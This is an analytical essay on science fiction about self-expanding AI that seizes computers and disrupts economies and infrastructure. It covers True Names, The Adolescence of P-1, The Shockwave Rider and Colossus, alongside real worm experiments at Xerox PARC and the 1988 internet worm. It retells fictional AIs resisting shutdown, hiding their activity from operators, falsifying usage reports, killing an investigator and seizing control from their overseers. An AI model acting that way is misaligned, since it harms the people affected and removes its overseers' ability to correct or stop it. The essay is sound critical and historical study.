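# Fiction about self-expanding AI that crashes markets and infrastructure

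## What these stories have in common, and the terms needed to compare them

In Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981), two human hackers and a hostile program fight over the world's networked computers until the three hold nearly all of the computers' processing power. Phone and video links freeze, nearly a billion people sit in front of blank screens, and the last headlines from the public databases are about the greatest data outage in history. The lost data and working hours are already enough to cause a major recession.

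Since the 1970s, novelists, short-story writers and film-makers have told stories in which software acquires computers, and then an economy breaks down or loses services it depends on, such as telephones, banking, electricity and transport. This software is self-expanding AI, meaning software that increases its own share of computing resources without instructions to do so, or beyond what its instructions allow. Computing resources, or compute, are processors, memory, storage and network capacity, and the electricity that runs them.

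This is a fairly small corner of science fiction. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, worked with critics and a writer from Japan's science fiction writers' association to pick 115 fictional AI systems. They scored each one on traits such as consciousness, human shape and connection to a network, and sorted the results statistically into four groups. Human-like characters were the largest group, with 46. Another 25 were what the researchers called infrastructure: highly networked systems, often with little physical presence, whose most common job is to run a facility. All 25 date from 1970 or later. In the paper's breakdown by period, infrastructure accounts for none of the 12 systems up to 1945, 14 of the 74 from 1946 to 1995, and 11 of the 29 after that, when it is the largest group. (The paper's running text gives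 different totals for the periods, so the shares are rough.)

The infrastructure group covers more than self-expanding AI, since an AI that manages a building need not try to take over other computers. The starting date also seems to depend partly on which stories were sampled. Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", in which the world telephone network comes alive, appeared in 1964, according to *Computers*, an entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. Still, it is plausible that writers mostly imagined AI as a kind of person, and began to imagine it as a kind of utility once computers were connected to telephone lines.

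### Robot uprisings, cyberattacks and worn-out machines

Three other sorts of story are easy to confuse with this one.

In a robot uprising, machines with bodies turn on the people who made them. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), whose artificial workers revolt, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Robots* interprets the play as a comment on slavery, class and social revolution. The robots attack people directly, and if the economy fails, it is because the people who ran it are dead. Self-expanding software does its damage through the loss of services, and may never physically touch anyone. *The Terminator* (1984) can reasonably be classed either way. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction treats it as a killer-robot film, while Osawa and colleagues put Skynet, the network behind the robots, in their infrastructure group.

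In a cyberattack story, people choose the targets for their own reasons, such as money or war, and use the software as a weapon. Cyberattack stories are harder to distinguish from stories about self-expanding AI when an attacker's program keeps spreading after the attacker has lost control of it. The definition of self-expanding AI includes growth beyond instructions, so such a story qualifies once nobody controls the program.

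Other fictional societies fail because an old machine wears out. The standard example is E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which humanity lives underground in separate rooms and the Machine supplies air, light, food, beds and communication links. Nobody alive understands the whole of it. The first faults are gasping noises in the music, mouldy artificial fruit and stinking bath water, which people complain about and then get used to. Later, beds fail to appear all over the world, and the committee in charge of repairs admits that the Mending Apparatus, which fixes everything else, needs mending itself. The air and light get worse. Finally, the entire communication system stops without warning, and people fight and die in the tunnels while the central power station runs down.

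Forster's Machine never takes anything in order to grow, though a few passages could suggest otherwise. Kuno, the story's rebel, says that "The Machine develops — but not on our lines". The Mending Apparatus also sends long white worms (repair tools, unrelated to the computing term) up to the surface, and they drag Kuno back underground with every loose bundle of fern and brushwood in the dell. This is the closest the Machine comes to gathering anything, and it happens because Kuno has left a gap in a tunnel. The narrator blames the Machine's hold over human life on the human desire for comfort. The Machine breaks down from poor maintenance, which a few competent engineers could have prevented, whereas self-expanding software is usually working properly when the trouble starts.

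### Four questions to ask of each story

The works differ a great deal in length, date and seriousness. Four questions make them comparable:

- How does the software get more computers?
- Why does it gather them?
- What makes the economy or the infrastructure fail?
- How does the story end?

The programs in these stories usually expand by copying themselves. A worm is a program that copies itself from one networked computer to another without help from a user. A virus spreads by attaching itself to other programs, and does nothing until someone runs one of them. The computer scientist Eugene Spafford made this distinction in *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991), his account of a program that got into thousands of computers in November 1988. Some of his contemporaries considered worms harmless and wanted to call any destructive program a virus. Spafford objected that intent and effect are sometimes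 hard to judge, so programs should be named for how they spread. His rule also suits fiction, where readers may not learn a program's intentions until the end.

Older fiction does not follow the modern distinction between viruses and worms. The program named VIRUS in David Gerrold's *When Harlie Was One* (1972) would now be called a worm, because it dials telephone numbers until it finds another computer, then breaks in and leaves a copy of itself.

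Reynolds (1989), in *The Helminthiasis of the Internet*, a memo in the series that documents internet standards, adds to the definition that a worm consumes its host's resources to maintain itself. It may need only enough to keep running and look for the next machine. Making many copies does not turn a worm into a more powerful program unless the copies can share a task. Spafford notes that researchers at Xerox PARC built worms to do this, so it is possible, but a writer whose program becomes cleverer as it spreads has to explain how the copies work together or leave it vague. Software can also gain computers without breaking into them, by renting them or because its owners keep giving it more.

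An optimiser is a system that chooses actions by how much they raise some measured quantity. A route planner, for example, scores possible routes for speed and picks the fastest. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives a stricter definition, which requires the system to search internally through possible outputs or plans and to contain an explicit representation of the objective it scores them by. The paper contrasts this with a bottle cap, which is very good at keeping water in a bottle but does not search through options. The optimiser in that case is the person who designed the cap.

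By that standard, an ordinary worm is closer to the bottle cap than to the route planner. The 1988 worm did a search of sorts when it guessed passwords from lists of common words, but by Spafford's description, its author had chosen a fixed set of ways for it to get into new machines. A program can therefore spread across a network without having a goal in any interesting sense.

An optimiser may have a reason to expand. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with a further goal, as most people pursue money. Computing resources are an obvious candidate, since many tasks go faster with more of them. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share instrumental goals such as survival and acquiring resources. The technical argument for it came decades after the first of these stories. An intelligence explosion is a feedback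 loop in which an AI improves its own design and so becomes better at improving it. A story can include expansion or self-improvement without the other, since an AI could redesign itself on one computer or fill a million computers without getting any smarter.

Writers can also give a machine simpler motives, such as hostility or an order that it carries out too literally. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), which The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction counts as a classic, robots are directed to serve people and guard them from harm. They set out to make everyone safe and happy, using permanent tranquillisation or lobotomy if necessary. The same motive works for software without a body.

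The stories' endings can be compared by who controls the computers, whether the services come back, and what was lost along the way. But the endings call for some suspicion, because Osawa and colleagues point out that writers produce science fiction mainly to entertain, and that the logic of a narrative may neglect real social conditions. For example, a clever trick that defeats the machine can make a good last chapter even if it wouldn't work in reality.

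### Four causes of collapse

The remaining question is what makes things fail, and summaries of these works tend to be vague about it. For example, "The AI crashed the economy" could describe at least four different events.

One is resource starvation, the failure of a system because other programs hold the processing time or bandwidth it needs. For example, a video call can freeze when a large backup starts uploading on the same connection. Nothing is broken and nobody meant any harm, and the call recovers when the upload finishes. The 1988 worm starved whole computers by infecting them repeatedly. Spafford reports that some became so loaded with running programs that they could do no further work. Others failed completely when they ran out of swap space (disk space used as overflow memory) or room in the table that lists running programs.

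Another cause is a fight over control of the machines, which can cause a crash that neither side wants. The outage in Vinge's novella is of this sort. A fight also leaves ordinary users short of computing power, so the two causes overlap, but in a fight each side takes more because the other does. This continues until one side wins or gives up, whereas an upload ends once the file has been transferred.

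Deliberate harm is probably what most people expect from a hostile AI. An everyday example is a sacked employee who deletes the customer records before leaving. In fiction, the software may cut off the electricity as a threat, as a punishment, or because the chaos helps it achieve another goal. Of the four causes, only this one requires the software to intend damage.

The last is the human attempt to switch the software off, which can also shut down things people need. This happened on a small scale in 1988. By five in the morning on 3 November, less than twelve hours after the worm's discovery, a group at Berkeley had worked out interim steps to halt it and sent them out by mailing list and on Usenet, a network of discussion groups. Some sites had meanwhile quarantined themselves by disconnecting from the internet, which according to Spafford slowed the spread of the instructions. The consequences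 are more serious in fiction, because if the software has moved into the computers that run hospitals and power stations, turning it off means turning those off as well.

Any of these can start a cascade, a chain of failures in which each breakdown overloads or disables the next part. When one of the three lifts in a tower block fails, the other two carry its passengers, wear out faster and become more likely to fail too. The Mending Apparatus in *The Machine Stops* is a worse case, because the broken part is the one that repairs all the others. Calling a failure a cascade describes how it spread without identifying what started it.

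Financial markets fit this scheme least well. In algorithmic trading, software decides what to buy and sell and carries out the trades. A flash crash is a very fast fall in market prices that largely reverses within minutes or hours. Prices can collapse even when every computer is working perfectly, because one program's selling lowers the price, and the lower price triggers selling by other programs. This is a cascade driven by falling prices rather than overloads. An AI could start one on purpose, or by selling for its own reasons without considering the effect on others, so the writer has to decide which.

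A plot can also mix the causes. For example, operators try to shut a program down, it resists, and the fight starves everyone else of computing. Asking what would have prevented the collapse helps separate them. A cap on the program's share of the world's computers would prevent starvation, but it wouldn't stop an AI that already controls one power station and intends to shut it down.

Many works have only some of these elements, and the later sections note which are missing. For example, The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls Gordon R. Dickson's "Computers Don't Argue" (1965) a foul-up story. Its computers do harm, but none of them is trying to expand. Frederik Pohl's *Man Plus* (1976) presents a secret takeover by computers as not necessarily bad. In much of the older fiction, "taking over" just means governing. Writers of that period often pictured an advanced computer as a machine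 the size of a building, which could rule a country from where it stood while the phones, banks and power stations kept working as before.

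## 1946 to 1977: from the central computer to the program that copies itself

In Murray Leinster's *A Logic Named Joe* (1946), every home has a "logic", a screen with keys that handles phone calls, television, share prices and the children's homework. A logic does little by itself and gets its answers from the tank, a building full of relays and recorded data that is connected to similar tanks all over the country. Leinster was the pen name of Will F. Jenkins. The Computer History Museum credits the story with seeing further ahead than most.

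Joe is a logic with a manufacturing fault too small for any gauge to measure. One Sunday a family goes out and leaves it switched on, and it explores the tank and resets the relays. Logics everywhere start offering to tell people how to do anything they want, and the circuits that normally censor the answers stop working. A maintenance worker jokingly asks how to get rid of his wife and receives a recipe for poison. A fourteen-year-old learns to counterfeit money, and there are fifty-four more robberies than usual within a day. On Monday, the technicians at the tank struggle to stop circuits that move credit balances from bank to bank. One of them expects everybody to go bankrupt except those who thought to ask for a big bank account.

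The narrator insists that Joe isn't vicious and only "wants to work right". The customers cause the financial damage by asking for things that are good for them but ruinous for everyone else. All the computers are working, and nobody is short of processing time.

When the narrator tells the technician to shut down the tank, the technician says they can't, because it has done the computing for every business office for years and distributes 94 per cent of all television programmes. Without it, people would return to a kind of civilisation they have forgotten how to run. Joe is much easier to deal with, because it controls the whole country's information service from a single machine. When the father of the family turns Joe off on the Sunday evening, the new service stops everywhere at once. The narrator, who repairs logics, finds Joe by asking a coin-operated logic for the address. He swaps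 Joe for another logic and puts it in his cellar.

D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), which became the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* in 1970, is about a huge American military computer. It becomes conscious and links up with its Soviet counterpart, and the two threaten to use nuclear weapons unless humanity submits to them. Colossus expands by only one computer, and it hardly needs more because it controls the missiles. It has no reason to wreck the economy, since it intends to govern. Atari Archives' *The computer in science fiction* treats the film as a long version of an old joke, in which scientists feed a computer all human knowledge, ask it whether there is a god, and get the reply "There is now."

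In Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", the world's telephone network becomes so interconnected that it wakes up, acts like a newborn baby and causes global chaos by taking over financial, transport and military systems, according to the journalist John Markoff, quoted in History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"*. The same page dates the story to 1961, three years earlier than The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction does, and reports that it inspired Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. Clarke's network has no central machine that anyone could remove, and it doesn't need to copy itself because it grows as people connect the exchanges to each other.

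### Programs that make telephone calls

David Gerrold's *When Harlie Was One* is mainly about HARLIE, a powerful but immature computer. VIRUS, a program that copies itself, is a side issue that comes up when one character asks another whether they remember it. In *Re: Bell Labs or Microsoft security?*, the security researcher Steven Bellovin (2003) credits Gerrold with being the first to describe both such a program and a "vaccine" program to remove it.

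May (1994), in *Brunner vs. Gerrold on "worms" and "viruses"*, had doubts about the date. May remembered interviews in which Gerrold described losing the virus section from the 1972 edition, and remembered him saying that he and his publishers put some of it back in later printings, after John Brunner's novel about worms had attracted attention. May was writing from memory and hadn't yet checked an old copy.

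Gerrold was probably not the first. Gregory Benford's *The Scarred Man Returns* reprints a 1970 story that has both a VIRUS and a VACCINE. May was puzzled that Gerrold's passage mentions a science-fiction author, and Benford is a reasonable guess for who that author was.

Benford's VIRUS is a fraud scheme. Sapiro, a minor executive at a computer company, hides a program in one of its machines with the help of his brother-in-law, Garner. The program dials random seven-digit telephone numbers, hangs up if a person answers, and copies its instructions to any computer of the same type. Each infected machine then makes its own calls and charges the few seconds they take to whichever customer's account it is using. Garner calculates that half the company's computers in North America will have the program within five months.

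Customers soon notice that standard jobs are taking longer. The two men set up as consultants and sell the cure for very high fees. Machines they haven't cleaned keep calling the ones they have, so the work never runs out. The slowdown, a mild case of resource starvation, brings in the customers, but the program itself gains nothing by spreading. The scheme collapses because Garner betrays Sapiro to the company, which sends men to kill him.

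In 1971, a year after Benford's story, Bob Thomas wrote Creeper, a real program that moved between mainframes on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and printed a message daring people to catch it. Palo Alto Networks' *Cybersecurity Canon Candidate Book Review* (2018) describes Creeper as one of the first computer viruses.

### Brunner's tapeworms

John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) supplied the word "worm", which researchers at Xerox borrowed for their experiments a few years later. The novel is set in an early 21st-century America that depends on a single data network, where only the government and the big corporations can keep secrets. Nick Haflinger has run away from a government school for gifted children and survives by reprogramming the network from public telephones to give himself new identities.

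Brunner named his programs after the tapeworm, a parasite with a head and a long train of segments. Each program has a head followed by pieces of code that act on databases and other systems. Characters release several of them during the book.

The pettiest worm is an act of revenge. Haflinger, then posing as a priest, insults a man called Fluckner, who sends out a worm to cancel all the utility services of Haflinger's church. The worm moves to another point in the network each time someone enters Haflinger's credit code, according to a passage circulated in SPC (2019), *Happy birthday Morris worm*, part of a mailing-list discussion among Unix veterans. Killing such a worm can take days, sometimes weeks. Haflinger writes a second worm to destroy Fluckner's.

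Another worm protects Hearing Aid, a confidential telephone service for people who need someone to listen. It scrambles network traffic if the authorities attack the worm. Haflinger notices enormous data backups and concludes that the government is preparing to attack the worm and then recover from the damage. He replaces it with one that nobody can remove without dismantling the whole network. Haflinger makes his worm impossible to switch off on purpose, as a deterrent, whereas people in Leinster's story can't switch off the tank because they have drifted into depending on it.

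Haflinger's last worm makes secrecy impossible. It publishes bribes, concealed crimes and experiments on children, and sends the details to the people most affected. It will also take over the distribution of money if the public votes for that. The government orders a nuclear strike on the town that sheltered him, and he breaks into the military computers and forges a counter-order just in time. The book ends hopefully, with the network still running.

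Each of these worms has an author, a target and a purpose that the author chose. None has the goal of acquiring more computers, and none changes its own purpose. In the categories used for these stories, *The Shockwave Rider* is a cyberattack novel with a sympathetic attacker. Its closest example of self-expanding AI is the worm that nobody can remove, but even that worm still does what Haflinger wrote it to do.

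### How P-1 grows

In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), the copying program has a mind and aims of its own. A good deal of the book follows the program's growth. Kirkus Reviews (1977) introduced Ryan as a troubleshooter in the computer industry.

In 1974, Gregory Burgess is an undergraduate at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, obsessed with the university's IBM System/360 mainframe. The supervisor is the part of the operating system that controls everything else on the machine. If Burgess can get the hardware to treat his program as the supervisor, he can do whatever he likes. He reserves a block of memory for experiments and labels it P-1 (for "Privileged One"), a name cryptic enough for the operators to overlook. But his experiments interfere with the university's work, and it expels him. He continues by renting time on commercial computers.

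The breakthrough comes from a real article about teaching matchboxes to play noughts and crosses, which *Odd book* (Cisin, 2020) identifies as Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* for March 1962. As the novel explains it, you label matchboxes for the situations that can come up in a game and put coloured beads in each. On each turn, you shake the right box, take out a bead and make the move its colour stands for. If the boxes lose, you remove a bead of the colour you used from each box that took part, and if they win, you add one. Bad moves slowly become rare, and eventually the boxes stop losing. Burgess applies the same method to breaking into a computer. His program drops routines that fail and tries others from a library on magnetic tape.

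Donald Byrd, who worked in academic computing at Indiana University, described the design in the magazine Byte (1981). Once Burgess can break into one computer, he writes a second learning program with wider goals. It must work out how to get into other computers over communications lines, take as much storage there as it can without interrupting the host's work, and find links from each computer to the next. Its secondary goal is to avoid detection, and it should delete itself entirely if the host's operation requires it.

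Wherever the program gets in, it sets up another P-1 block and copies itself there, along with everything it has learned, including from failed attempts. Later copies therefore start with more experience. The program also has a routine that works out what any piece of machine code does, and another that writes new code to perform a given function. Ryan calls the second routine a source of creativity.

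Burgess starts transmitting on 14 September 1974. The program takes over 114 systems, on its first day according to Kirkus Reviews and within two days according to Byrd. Burgess loses his nerve and sends a routine to destroy it, but the routine fails and the program stops answering him.

P-1 has 7,700 systems by the time it begins keeping a history of its decisions to guide later ones. It falsifies usage reports and disables the blinking lights that would show a machine was busy. Long-distance communication is expensive, so it hides the cost inside the banks' computers. It reads Shakespeare and the daily newspapers in the files of publishers that typeset by computer. Three years after the launch, the mainframe at the company where Burgess now works stops and types "Call Gregory". P-1 tells him it has 20,195 systems, nearly every computer in the United States, with 5,805 MB of memory in total.

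That is about 0.29 MB per machine. The PorPor Books Blog's *Book Review* (2011) gives 3 MB as the memory of a top university mainframe of the period, so P-1's average host has about a tenth of that. The 20,195 machines together have less memory than an ordinary laptop now.

The last status report that Burgess saw in 1974 is harder to reconcile with these figures. The Palo Alto Networks review gives it as 114 systems and 266,098K, or 2.3 MB each, eight times the later average. The program may have captured the largest machines first. The figure could also be an error, since the same sentence of the review changes 114 to 144.

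### Hunger, fear and the end of the book

P-1 tells Burgess how it became conscious. The instruction to look for more resources worked like hunger, and the instruction to avoid detection worked like fear. Given enough memory, these two drives were sufficient to produce a mind.

The leap to consciousness is hard to evaluate, but the account of P-1's behaviour is better than it may sound. Burgess tells the program to acquire storage, and a deleted program has none, so staying alive serves that goal even though he never orders it. The goals that Byrd quotes also don't include obeying Burgess, so resisting the destruct routine is consistent with them. The order to delete itself for the sake of the host is harder to reconcile with the story, because a program that kept to this rule would not end up telling its creator, "Gregory, I don't want to die." In Byrd's summary, P-1 overrides its programming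 within 48 hours, but the comparison with hunger and fear doesn't explain why it would drop that rule and keep the other two.

Byrd compared the book with James P. Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), in which researchers deliberately give a computer on a space station a survival instinct and then attack it to see what it does. A character in that novel warns that a rational system with such a drive would experiment until it found a way to neutralise threats, which might include people. In Ryan's novel, the drive instead develops from two instructions meant to help a student avoid getting caught.

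P-1 then pursues resources that nobody told it to seek. It funds Burgess and a scientist called Hundley to build Crysto, an experimental memory kept at very low temperatures. The 4 GB unit they plan could hold all of P-1. P-1 has also learned that it is most vulnerable to power cuts and people, so it tries to get into a secret military computer in West Virginia, at a site that can run without outside help for long periods. It has spread across a continent, but it now wants to live in one well-defended building, like the computers in older fiction.

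After the attempted break-in, a naval investigator named Burke starts tracking P-1. He makes Burgess and Hundley go to the military site, where they persuade P-1 to act as the site's security monitor. P-1 decides that Burke is dangerous and alters a flight controller's screen, so that the controller gives bad instructions and Burke's plane crashes. The army then attacks the site. P-1 tries to leave over the microwave links, but the soldiers destroy the antennas. They kill Burgess when he tries to protect the computer, and P-1 sets off the remaining explosives and destroys the building. Months later, Burgess's widow, Linda, types "p 1" at a terminal in Waterloo. The reply is "OOLCAY ITAY", pig Latin for "cool it".

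### Could it have run on 1970s computers?

Reviewers mostly liked P-1 as a character. Kirkus Reviews found the technical details almost impossible to follow but didn't mind, because P-1 was "outrageously fetching". PaperBackSwap's page for *The Adolescence of P-1* has a blurb, credited to The New York Times, that praises the idea of a computer with awesome powers and the emotions of a baby. A Canadian television film, *Hide and Seek*, followed in 1984.

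Byrd was the main dissenter. He objected mainly to the way P-1 becomes intelligent, though his article is often remembered as a complaint about hardware. He did suggest that Ryan could have set the story in the 1990s, on "IBM 390s", with a genius for a hero. (IBM launched a System/390 in 1990.) But he considered these minor changes that would give the story only "some measure of plausibility".

Byrd roughly estimated that P-1 had 250 times the memory and speed of the CDC CYBER 205, then the largest computer in existence. He thought this would make no difference, and used chess as an example. A CYBER 205 would need at least 10<sup>105</sup> years to examine all of the roughly 10<sup>120</sup> possibilities, so a machine 250 times faster could not finish either. He also denied that P-1 could learn English by reading. Looking up each word in a dictionary, as early translation programs did, would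 bring it no nearer to understanding. Researchers in 1981 could not write a program that understood English as well as a third grader, even with a human to teach it, and P-1 had no teacher.

Byrd's argument was reasonable given the evidence in 1981, but its central point has turned out to be wrong. Large language models learn fluent English from huge quantities of text, without anyone explaining what the words mean. The chess example is also weaker than it looks, because it concerns perfect play by exhaustive search, and a program can learn to play very well without searching everything. Ryan had no method that would have worked, but his picture of a program that teaches itself English from publishers' files is closer to what happened than Byrd's view that it would get nothing out of them.

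The hardware objection, which Byrd treated as the easy one to fix, has held up much better. Training a modern language model takes vastly more computation than 250 supercomputers from 1981 could have provided in any reasonable time. Cisin was still making a version of this point in 2020, half-jokingly.

Byrd's estimate was also generous because it added up 20,195 computers as if they were one, when they were communicating over telephone lines. At 9,600 bits per second, which was fast for the time, sending one average machine's memory to another would take about four minutes. P-1 could have used its hosts to store many copies of itself or to try many break-ins at once, but holding a conversation with a mind spread across all of them would have been painfully slow. P-1 could also use only the memory each host could spare.

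### Why P-1 doesn't crash anything

P-1 controls nearly every computer in America but does little damage. It takes over the banks' systems and uses them to hide its bills. It causes a few deaths, including Burke's, and stops the mainframe at Burgess's office long enough to send a message. The markets don't crash, and the electricity and telephones keep working.

This follows from the goals Burgess gave it. A hidden program has to leave its hosts running normally, because a slow computer makes people investigate. Some jobs on the real System/360 had lacked that restraint. Paul Winalski, a former engineer at the computer maker DEC, recalled in the same discussion as SPC that IBM mainframe users of the 1960s knew of jobs that resubmitted themselves until they filled the queue and crashed the system. The programs were trivial, and operators knew about them because of the damage they did.

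Hiding also limits growth. If P-1 had kept up the pace of its first two days, it would have had all 20,195 systems within a week, but in the novel this takes about three years. A shortage of computers with communication links may explain some of the delay, but a program that takes only what its hosts won't miss is bound to grow more slowly than one that doesn't hide. P-1 also depends on the economy, because somebody has to pay for the electricity, repair the machines and buy new ones, so a depression would be bad for it too.

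A writer who wants both a secret takeover and a general collapse needs a reason for the secrecy to end. The program could make a mistake, or take more computing capacity than its hosts can spare once it is too big to remove. Someone could also find it and start switching computers off. Ryan has people discover P-1, but by then it has installed itself at a military base, and the army sends soldiers there instead of shutting down the country's computers.

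## 1980 to 1988: the first network worms and the worldwide depression in True Names

John Shoch and Jon Hupp, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), recommended *The Adolescence of P-1* to anyone who liked both science fiction and programs that run on many machines at once. They had written several such programs themselves, and one had run out of control overnight. They described the experiments in a company report, *Notes on the "Worm" programs* (1980), and then in a journal paper, *The "Worm" Programs* (1982).

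PARC had over 100 Altos, computers built for one user each, on a local network called Ethernet. At night many of them did nothing except test their own memory. Shoch and Hupp wanted to use them as one computer with 100 processors. They had once imagined a program, modelled on the monster in the film *The Blob*, that would spread through hundreds of machines at night and retreat with its results as people came in to work. One researcher called such programs "vampire programs".

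A worm at PARC consisted of segments, each running on a different computer and carrying the number of machines the worm should have. To fill a vacancy, a segment worked its way up the network addresses, querying each machine to see whether it was free. The memory test running on an idle Alto would reply that it was. The segment then requested a restart over the network and supplied a copy of itself as the program to load. It couldn't break in, because an Alto had to accept the request first. Shoch and Hupp also left out the code for using a disk, so a worm couldn't damage one left in the drive.

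Each segment of a worm regularly sent its status to all the others, which takes n(n − 1) messages for n segments. That is 6 messages for three machines and 9,900 for a hundred, but many worms needed only three or four machines. If a segment stopped reporting for long enough, the others treated it as failed and selected one of the remaining segments to find a replacement.

Shoch and Hupp found practical uses for this. One worm put a cartoon of the day on screens around the building. Another was an alarm clock that telephoned people, and a third tested the network on as many as 120 machines. When that test ended, each machine waited a roughly random time before restarting, because 120 Altos all trying to reload the memory test from one server could overwhelm it.

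### The night the worm got loose

The accident happened after Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight to exercise the control mechanism. In the morning they found dozens of crashed machines. When they restarted one, the worm loaded itself again and crashed the machine. Some machines that might have been running segments of the worm were in locked rooms.

Their best guess was that a copy of the program had become corrupted on its way to another machine. Each new segment then crashed before it could join the worm, so the worm stayed below its target size and kept looking for machines. Nobody had programmed it to keep growing, and a few working machines would have ended the search. It went through 100 machines because the ones that crashed didn't count toward the target.

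Shoch and Hupp had worried about something like this and built in an emergency stop, a special message that made every segment quit. It worked, and left 100 dead machines around the building.

They later identified other ways for a worm to grow past its target size. For example, a worm might have two segments at opposite ends of a cable. If someone disconnects the middle, each segment loses contact with the other and adds a replacement, so there are two worms once the cable is reconnected. They wrote a "worm watcher" to monitor the network and shrink or stop any worm that grew past a limit. After the test period the worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month.

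Shoch and Hupp took the word "worm" and two long quotations from John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider*, but they owed the book less than the name suggests. They were already experimenting when a colleague, S. Weyer, pointed out the resemblance, and they considered Brunner's all-powerful tapeworm "quite beyond our current capabilities". Unlike Brunner's tapeworm, which nobody could kill, their worm was designed so that a single message would kill it.

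In 1981, The Christian Science Monitor's *The worm that invades computers* gave newspaper readers a more alarming version. The columnist wrongly wrote that the worm destroyed whatever programs the other computers were running. It took over only idle machines, and the only program it displaced was the memory test. The columnist was right that the worm needed Ethernet and one particular kind of computer, and so had little chance of escaping.

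The columnist also thought that the worm, a program for distributing cartoons, did "essentially what Roszak has in mind" in *Bugs*, a forthcoming novel by Theodore Roszak. The columnist's evidence was the publisher's announcement card, which described an infestation of voracious bugs in the world's computers that would bring modern society to a halt. The worm did nothing on that scale, even on its worst night.

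### A search that uses up the world's computers

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, wrote *True Names* between June 1979 and January 1980, before the Xerox report came out. *True Risks?*, Abbate's study of the novella's influence on computing, quotes his account of where the idea came from. While using a computer anonymously, he got into a typed conversation with a stranger, and each tried to work out who the other was. Vinge gave up and said he had to go, claiming that he was a personality simulator and would soon give himself away.

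In Vinge's future, skilled users connect to the network through electrodes on the scalp and experience it as a landscape of swamps and castles. The best hackers call themselves warlocks. They hide their legal names because anyone who learns a warlock's "true name" can blackmail them or report them to the police. Federal agents have identified Roger Pollack, a writer of interactive novels in northern California, as the warlock Mr. Slippery. They force him to inform on another member of his group, the Mailman.

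The Mailman communicates only through an old-fashioned printer and can take days to answer. For thirty years, the US government has relied on programs to allocate resources, suggest laws and outline military strategy, and someone has been altering those programs. Investigators can check only the older departments directly, and about 30 per cent of the programs there show tampering. They discovered the tampering because a few offices of the Federal Screw Standards Commission still kept their main records on paper.

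Pollack teams up with Erythrina, one of the most powerful warlocks. She suspects that the Mailman's replies are slow because they come from the asteroid belt, and that it is the advance party of an alien invasion. The government gives them access to its systems so that they can look for the transmissions. They then take over more and more computers, and have a decent reason each time:

- They borrow the computing resources of several hundred people, after making sure that air traffic control and hospital life support won't suffer. They find no aliens.
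- They take non-critical capacity along the main networks and become the biggest users in North America within seconds. An ordinary user might notice only slower responses.
- The signs of tampering point to the military, so they seize computers in Europe and Asia and use them to break into the American military network. The government now fears them more than the Mailman and sends helicopter gunships to Pollack's house. He diverts them.
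- An opponent with the appearance of DON.MAC, another warlock, takes control of a laser satellite and aims it at the house. Erythrina destroys the satellite with another one, and the three fight for every processor they can reach.

This fight causes the great outage. Thousands of aircraft are circling over airports from London to Christchurch, and local computers can't land them all before some run out of fuel. DON.MAC calls the damage "just the fallout of our battle" and says it would take more than a year to repair even if the three let go immediately.

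Pollack and Erythrina are human and, at least at first, on the government's side. The Mailman's programs had been running for years without anyone losing their telephone service. The outage comes when Pollack and Erythrina take over enough computers to find the Mailman and it defends itself. In Vinge's story, unlike Ryan's, a secret takeover ends in a general collapse because the people hunting the program need as many computers as it has. A limit on how much of the network one user could take over would have helped, but the government had just given these two users extraordinary privileges.

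DON.MAC proposes that the three of them rule together. Erythrina has worked out that he is a simulation the Mailman made from the real DON.MAC. The simulation cuts the power and communications to her part of Providence, Rhode Island, and she has to tell Pollack her real name and address so he can reconnect her. Together they take the simulation apart. As it loses, missiles explode in their silos across the middle of the United States.

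The two humans can now rule the world themselves. Erythrina runs a simulation and finds that they would have to destroy at least four major cities and set up a secret police. They decide against ruling and carefully restart the world's communications before giving up their powers.

Ten weeks later there is a depression. Officials blame programming errors and vandalism by hackers. Vinge says little about the economics, and it is a little hard to see how an outage that seems to last less than an hour could do this much harm. The damage to records is probably more important than the lost time. The government had depended on its databases to distribute money and supplies, and the fight wrecked them. Pollack is still repairing the Social Security records, and the welfare system probably won't work properly until October.

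### What the Mailman turns out to be

A friend warns Pollack that something like the Mailman is still active and that its style resembles Erythrina's. He travels to Providence with a pistol, but the teenage security guards at her building take it from him. Erythrina, who knows what the Mailman was, is Debby Charteris, an elderly woman who started out as a keypunch operator and has had a stroke.

About ten years earlier, a team at the National Security Agency tried to automate the protection of computer systems. They wrote a small "kernel" that would run inside a large system and gradually gain power and awareness, regardless of its operators' policies or mistakes. Their managers cancelled the project, perhaps because they feared creating a Frankenstein's monster or losing their own jobs. The program was also slow and very expensive to run. Debby thinks somebody carelessly left a copy behind.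 It grew because it was designed to, and because the networks around it kept getting bigger.

The Mailman did what its designers had asked by protecting the system from everyone, including its owners. Debby suspects that it would eventually have tried nuclear blackmail. A program that has to keep a system safe regardless of its operators' mistakes has a reason to take control away from them, which makes the Mailman's motive better worked out than P-1's, which depends on hunger and fear turning into a personality.

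Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote an afterword for the 1984 edition of Vinge's book. He warned about programs designed to make themselves more powerful, and thought the slightest carelessness could lead such programs to put their own goals ahead of ours. He gave the Mailman as his example of a machine that "has motives of its very own". This doesn't quite fit Debby's account, in which the motive came from the NSA.

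The Mailman replied slowly because it needed hours of processing to produce a few seconds of conscious thought, not because it was far away. In several years it had been self-aware for only fifteen or twenty hours. Simpler programs such as DON.MAC handled anything urgent. During the fight, Pollack and Erythrina found hundreds of trillions of bytes of code that held most of the Mailman's mind. The code seemed to do nothing, but they scrambled it to be safe.

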